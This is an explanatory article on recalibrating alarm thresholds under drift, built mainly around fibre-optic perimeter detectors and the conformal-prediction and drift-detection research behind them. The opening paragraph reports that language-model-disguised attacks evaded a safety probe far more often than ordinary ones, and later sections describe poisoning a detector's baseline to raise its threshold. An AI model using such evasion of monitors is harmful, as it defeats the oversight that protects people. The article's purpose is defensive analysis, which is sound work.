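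Neither Piet and colleagues nor *Beyond AUROC* tested attacks aimed at the detector itself. Kramár and colleagues found that their chosen probe missed 8.6% of ordinary short attacks but 42% of those that a language model had disguised. Yun and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the image detector. At a 5% false positive rate, the detector had caught 99% of the images from a standard attack. When the attack also tried to keep the detector's score low, between 77% and 79% of attempts fooled the classifier and escaped detection. At a 50% false positive rate, more than a quarter still succeeded.

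## Perimeter alarms on optical fibre and continuous recalibration

A perimeter alarm, like a chatbot's safety filter, has to catch people who may be trying to get past it. Some sites bury an ordinary telecom fibre along the fence and send laser pulses into one end. The glass scatters a little light back from every point, and this light changes when footsteps or digging strain the fibre. The time the light takes to return shows where the strain occurred, so one fibre can act as a long row of vibration sensors.

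Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Consistent Risk Calibration for Open-World Alarm Filtering*, describe a system that decides which vibrations reach a guard. It cuts the signal into windows, which in their simulation last 0.2 seconds and cover 600 metres of fibre, and processes each one in four steps:

1. A physical check discards the window if the vibration is too spread out, too similar along the whole stretch or too close to the noise level. A person near the fibre should cause a clear disturbance in one place.
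2. A recogniser made of 300 decision trees estimates the probability of each kind of disturbance it knows. The score is the total probability of the threatening kinds, such as walking and digging.
3. If the score is above the threshold, the guard gets an alarm.
4. If the score is lower but the recogniser isn't confident about any kind of disturbance, the window goes to a review queue. The system discards the rest.

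The threshold is a quantile of the scores of verified negatives, which are windows that someone has confirmed contain no intrusion. Background noise and coupling (how well the ground passes vibrations to the fibre) change over hours and seasons, so the right threshold changes too.

### The price of fewer false alarms

Hou and colleagues tested the effect of drift in a simulation. Over twelve stages, they raised the background noise by about 60% and electrical interference by 45%, and weakened the coupling by 20%. They compared a fixed threshold with one they kept recomputing from a sliding window of recent verified negatives. The target false positive rate was 5%.

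| Measure | Fixed threshold | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 11.1% | 3.3% |
| Sensitivity to strong intrusions | 65.9% | 58.5% |
| Sensitivity to weak intrusions | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| Harmless windows sent for review | 4.3% | 9.5% |

For every 10,000 harmless windows, recalibration removed about 780 false alarms but added about 520 reviews, so the number of windows somebody had to look at fell only from 1,540 to 1,280. After recalibration, the system also missed seven more of every 100 strong intrusions.

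The drift did much more damage than the threshold reset. In the same kind of simulation without drift, the system caught 99.8% of familiar intrusions with a false positive rate of 1.2%. With drift, it missed about a third of them even at the old threshold. The reset made no difference to the detection of weak intrusions. Those that passed the physical check scored above both the old and new thresholds, and the check had already discarded the rest, so no threshold could recover them.

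The 3.3% also looks better than it is, because it counts all familiar harmless windows, while the 5% target applies only to those that pass the physical check. Among those that passed, the rate may still have been above 5%.

An alarm rate of 3.3% per window would also be too high for a guard to handle. At five windows a second, one 600-metre stretch produces 432,000 windows a day, which would mean about 14,000 alarms. Most real windows contain no disturbance and should score lower than the simulated disturbances, but a working site would still need a much stricter target.

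Hou and colleagues also used real recordings from three public collections, which show what happens when a new harmless disturbance appears. The system had never met watering, vehicles, or a combination of skateboarding and gate movements. With the old thresholds, it raised alarms on 90% of the watering windows, 98% of the vehicle windows and 31% of the others. Adding verified examples to the calibration data cut these rates to 7%, 8% and 5%. The physical check rejected none of the watering, skateboard or gate windows, since all of them really do shake the ground near the fibre. (The vehicle recordings came from a single sensor, so the check couldn't run.)

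One result suggests that ordinary changes on a real fibre matter too. Hou and colleagues found a false positive rate of 3.0% when they shuffled the windows of one collection before splitting them into calibration and test data, and 11.1% when they kept neighbouring recordings together. The second rate is uncertain because the test had few harmless windows (95% confidence interval 5.5% to 21.2%), but that test is closer to how a site would use the detector.

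### A quantile over a recent window

A sliding window has to be long enough to give a precise quantile and short enough to keep up with the drift. Suppose guards verify 200 negatives a day, and harmless scores follow a bell curve whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation every day. For a target of 5%, the results would be:

| Negatives in the window | Days covered | Average false positive rate | Typical random error |
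|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 5.5% | 1.7 points |
| 1,000 | 5 | 7.9% | 1.0 point |
| 4,000 | 20 | 18.4% | 1.0 point |

The longest window is the worst choice here because half of its scores are more than ten days old. If the scores were stable, it would be the best choice, with a random error of about 0.3 points. The right length therefore depends on how fast the scores drift, which the operator has to estimate from the same data.

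Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, found this trade-off in a detector of unfamiliar images. They wanted to limit misses, so their window held recent confirmed events instead of non-events. After a sudden change, a window of 5,000 adapted sooner than one of 10,000 but never got as close to the best threshold. They also tried emptying the window as soon as they detected a change and sending every image to a person until enough new data had arrived, which is safe but requires a lot of human work.

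### An online rule

The second approach stores no window at all. It moves the threshold slightly after every verified negative:

τ(t+1) = τ(t) + η(err(t) − α).

τ is the threshold, α is the target false positive rate and η is the step size. err(t) is 1 if the negative raised an alarm and 0 if it didn't. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.01, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.0095 and each negative without an alarm lowers it by 0.0005. One false alarm and 19 negatives without an alarm cancel out, so the threshold stays level only if 5% of negatives raise an alarm.

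The rule comes from *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), which uses it to adjust which percentile to use, so that a model's prediction ranges stay wide enough as the data change. In *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (2023), Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani apply the correction directly to the threshold and show that the older method is a special case.

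The rule's long-run guarantee takes only a few lines to prove. Adding up the updates from the first negative to the T-th gives

τ(T+1) − τ(1) = η × (number of false alarms − αT).

Dividing by ηT shows that the observed false positive rate differs from α by exactly (τ(T+1) − τ(1))/(ηT). Now suppose all scores lie between 0 and B, and the threshold starts in that range. If it ever reaches B, no score can exceed it, so the next move is down. If it falls below 0, every score exceeds it, so the next move is up. It can therefore never end up more than B + η from where it started, and the observed rate stays within

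(B + η) / (ηT)

of α. For η = 0.01, B = 1 and T = 10,000, the bound is 1.01/100, or about 0.01. A target of 5% therefore gives between about 4% and 6% over those 10,000 negatives. The proof doesn't assume that the scores are independent or that their distribution stays the same.

This guarantee covers only the average. A fence with a false positive rate of 1% by day and 9% by night satisfies it if day and night supply equally many negatives. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* that, with a constant step size, the threshold will eventually move so far that every harmless input raises an alarm, and at other times so far that none does, even if the data never change. Both will keep recurring, though they may be extremely rare if the steps are small. Shrinking the steps over time prevents this when conditions are stable, and an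 operator can enlarge them again after a change.

Like CFAR in radar, the rule also guarantees nothing about sensitivity, because intrusions don't appear in the formula.

A smaller step makes the threshold steadier but weakens the bound. With η = 0.001, the bound after 10,000 negatives is ten percentage points, which is useless for a target of 5%. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) describes the same trade-off after a sudden change. Large steps restore the target quickly but make the threshold swing back and forth, while small steps leave it wrong for a long time. The paper's solution is to run several versions with different settings and combine them.

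The rule also raises the threshold much faster than it lowers it. With η = 0.01 and a 5% target, 22 false alarms in a row raise it by more than 0.2, but lowering it by 0.2 takes 400 negatives in a row without a false alarm. At 200 verified negatives a day, a fence would be less sensitive than necessary for at least two days after a storm passed.

### Deciding when to recalibrate

An operator who doesn't want the threshold to move constantly can wait for evidence of a change before adjusting it. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) describes how most drift tests work. The software takes a window of recent inputs, summarises each one, measures how far the summaries differ from those of a reference set, and raises a drift alarm if the difference exceeds a limit. For recalibration, the detector's own score is a natural summary.

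A drift alarm has its own threshold and can raise false alarms. An hourly test with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time would average more than one a day. The actual rate is hard to predict because successive tests share most of their data. Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2022), in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, show that reusing the threshold set for the first test makes the false alarm rate in later tests unknown and lower, often by orders of magnitude. The test then takes longer to detect a real change. They simulate the series of tests on reference data and set the thresholds so that the chance of a false alarm is the same at every step. With a chance of 1 in 1,000, an hourly test would raise a false drift alarm about every six weeks.

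Even an accurate test can detect changes that don't matter. Cobb and Van Looveren give the example of a wildlife camera whose night pictures always differ from a reference set that includes daytime ones. A fence alarm beside a road would have the same problem at rush hour, so its operator should compare each period with similar periods in the past.

Sample size also affects which shifts a test detects. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, increased the share of men in samples of chest X-rays. Their test never detected the change with 500 images, and with 4,000 it did so only after a 40% increase. On a fibre, a test may instead detect shifts too small to matter. If the fibre's 432,000 daily windows were independent, a test could easily detect a shift of a hundredth of a standard deviation, which would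 raise a 5% false positive rate to only 5.1%.

Kore and colleagues also found that the arrival of COVID-19 triggered their drift test while the classifier's AUC hardly changed. A more useful way to check a threshold is to measure the false positive rate on verified negatives that were not used to set it. Hou and colleagues recommend recalibrating when the confidence interval for that rate lies above the target, after equipment changes, or when a new harmless disturbance appears.

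*Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no fixed drift-alarm threshold is best for every dataset, model and way of adapting. It also proves that the best changing threshold does at least as well as the best fixed one. The second result is modest, because a fixed threshold is a special case of a changing one, and finding a good changing threshold is still difficult.

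After each drift alarm, their method runs three models side by side for a while: one that adapted slightly before the alarm, one that adapted at the alarm and one that didn't adapt. It lowers the drift-alarm threshold if the early model is the most accurate and raises the threshold if the unchanged model is. On airline data, this cut the number of drift alarms from 36 to 3 and raised accuracy from 48.6% to 58.3%. When the same model stopped learning between drift alarms, accuracy rose by only 1.3 points, and with another drift test it fell from 55.6% to 52.2%. The method also needs correct labels soon after each alarm, which few perimeter sites would have.

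### When guards check only the alarms

Guards normally investigate only alarms, so the easiest negatives to collect are false alarms, which are a badly biased sample. Suppose 500 of 10,000 harmless windows raise an alarm, which matches a 5% target. If the operator sets the next threshold from those 500 alone, only 25 will exceed it, and the true false positive rate will drop to 0.25%. The online rule also fails if it is updated only on false alarms. Each one raises the threshold and nothing lowers it, so 53 false alarms are enough to move it from 0.5 to above 1, where the detector can never raise another alarm.

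Recalibrating on only the quiet windows causes the opposite error. The new threshold flags 5% of the remaining 9,500 windows in addition to the original 500, so the rate rises to 9.75%, and to 14.3% after another round.

The standard remedy is to check a random sample of quiet windows and give each checked window more weight. In experiments by Vishwakarma and colleagues, experts labelled every flagged image and 20% of the unflagged ones, and each labelled unflagged image counted five times. For the online rule, *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) divides each correction by the probability that somebody would check that input. If guards check 1% of quiet windows, each checked window lowers the threshold by 0.05 instead of 0.0005. The threshold moves by the right amount on average but fluctuates more, so the operator needs a smaller η.

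Some systems get feedback only on the inputs they pass to a person. For these systems, *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) shows that randomly checking a share of about T^(−1/3) of the inputs, where T is the number of inputs, is enough for a long-run guarantee. That is 4.6% of 10,000 inputs, or 1% of a million.

Random checks give a good estimate of the false positive rate, but on most fences intrusions are so rare that a guard who checked 1% of quiet windows would find none.

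### Intrusions in the baseline

Missed intrusions can be counted among the supposed negatives and raise the threshold, as unnoticed jailbreaks can in a sample of chatbot prompts. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, found that this usually lowers the false positive rate below its target and makes the detector miss more events. Suppose 1,000 supposed negatives include 20 intrusions, which have the highest scores. A 5% target leaves 50 scores above the threshold, but only 30 of them are harmless, so the actual false positive rate is 3.1%. The operator sees fewer false alarms than expected and has no obvious reason to suspect a problem. The next intrusion is then more likely to be missed and added to the baseline.

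Deleting the highest scores as a precaution also removes harmless windows, which makes the threshold too low. If the operator deletes the top 50, they lose 30 harmless windows along with the 20 intrusions, and the new threshold gives a false positive rate of about 8%. Bashari and colleagues instead have a person label the highest-scoring inputs and remove only the confirmed events. In the example, labelling the top 50 would find all 20 intrusions. This works less well for intrusions with ordinary scores, but those also raise the threshold less.

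### An intruder who raises the baseline

An intruder could also raise the threshold on purpose with harmless disturbances. For example, someone could rattle the fence every evening while walking a dog. Video confirms that nobody is breaking in, so the guards correctly record the 0.2-second windows as negatives. With 1,000 negatives in the sliding window and a 5% target, 50 high-scoring ones are enough to set the threshold, and ten seconds of rattling produces that many.

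Someone who can tamper with the guards' records can disrupt recalibration without touching the fence. In *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026) calculate how much false feedback weakens the online rule's guarantee. If 200 of 10,000 records report a false alarm that never happened, the bound in the earlier example grows from 1.0 to 4.9 percentage points. With a 5% target, the actual false-alarm rate could then be almost zero, and the detector would probably miss most intrusions too.

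One defence from Wang and colleagues treats any reported alarm as false when the threshold is above the highest possible score, because no alarm can have occurred. This stops the threshold from rising indefinitely, but by then the detector can no longer raise alarms. Wang and colleagues tested their methods on general prediction tasks, and the fibre simulation had no adversary, so nobody has yet shown how well a recalibrated fence would resist an attack.

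### Limits on automatic changes

Hou and colleagues recommend accepting a negative only if evidence other than the detector's score supports it, such as video or maintenance logs. They would quarantine new negatives first, limit how many can come from one episode, and set some aside to check the result. The limit per episode would stop the ten-second attack, but not someone who came back every evening for weeks.

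Quarantine gives a site time to discover a break-in before data from the break-in enters the baseline, but it makes the baseline data older, as waiting for a diagnosis does in a hospital. In the earlier drift example, a one-week quarantine would raise the average false positive rate with the shortest window from 5.5% to about 18%, which makes a week too long for a site with fast drift.

Limiting the step size slows an attacker down. If the threshold can rise by at most 0.01 a day, raising it by 0.3 takes a month. Correcting for a real increase in noise would take just as long, and guards would have to deal with the false alarms in the meantime. Downward moves don't need such a strict limit, since they mainly create extra work for the guards rather than missed intrusions.

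A patient attacker can stay within any daily limit, so the software should also compare the current threshold with a frozen one, set when the site last tested the whole system. Running both takes little extra computation because they use the same scores. Guards can check a random sample of the windows that would have raised an alarm at the frozen threshold but don't at the current one, since these are the most informative. In the drift simulation, roughly 8% of harmless windows and 7% of strong intrusions would fall into this group if the current threshold were always the higher of the two. The frozen threshold will eventually be wrong too, but comparing the two shows how far the current threshold has moved through many small changes.

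Sensitivity needs a separate test, such as having staff walk or dig near the fibre at times the guards don't know. Such tests can reveal a serious failure, but reliably detecting a smaller one, such as the drop from 65.9% to 58.5%, would take about 670 staged intrusions before the change and 670 after. Software could instead add recorded intrusions to the live signal, as neuroscientists add artificial synaptic events to recorded noise. This allows thousands of tests with little effort, but the recordings must be scaled to the current coupling, or they will make the detector seem more sensitive than it is.

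A person should approve large threshold changes, and the limit for automatic changes is easier to judge by lost detections than by the change in score. A site might let the software make small changes but require approval for any update that loses more than five of every 100 test intrusions, or that moves the threshold more than 0.1 above the frozen reference. The person needs to see which negatives caused the change and the results of the test intrusions. Hou and colleagues also advise keeping the previous threshold and its data, so that the site can restore them if the false positive rate or the detection of test events gets worse. If the noise really has increased enough to call for a large change, it may be better to leave the threshold where it is and send out more patrols until the fibre is quiet again.
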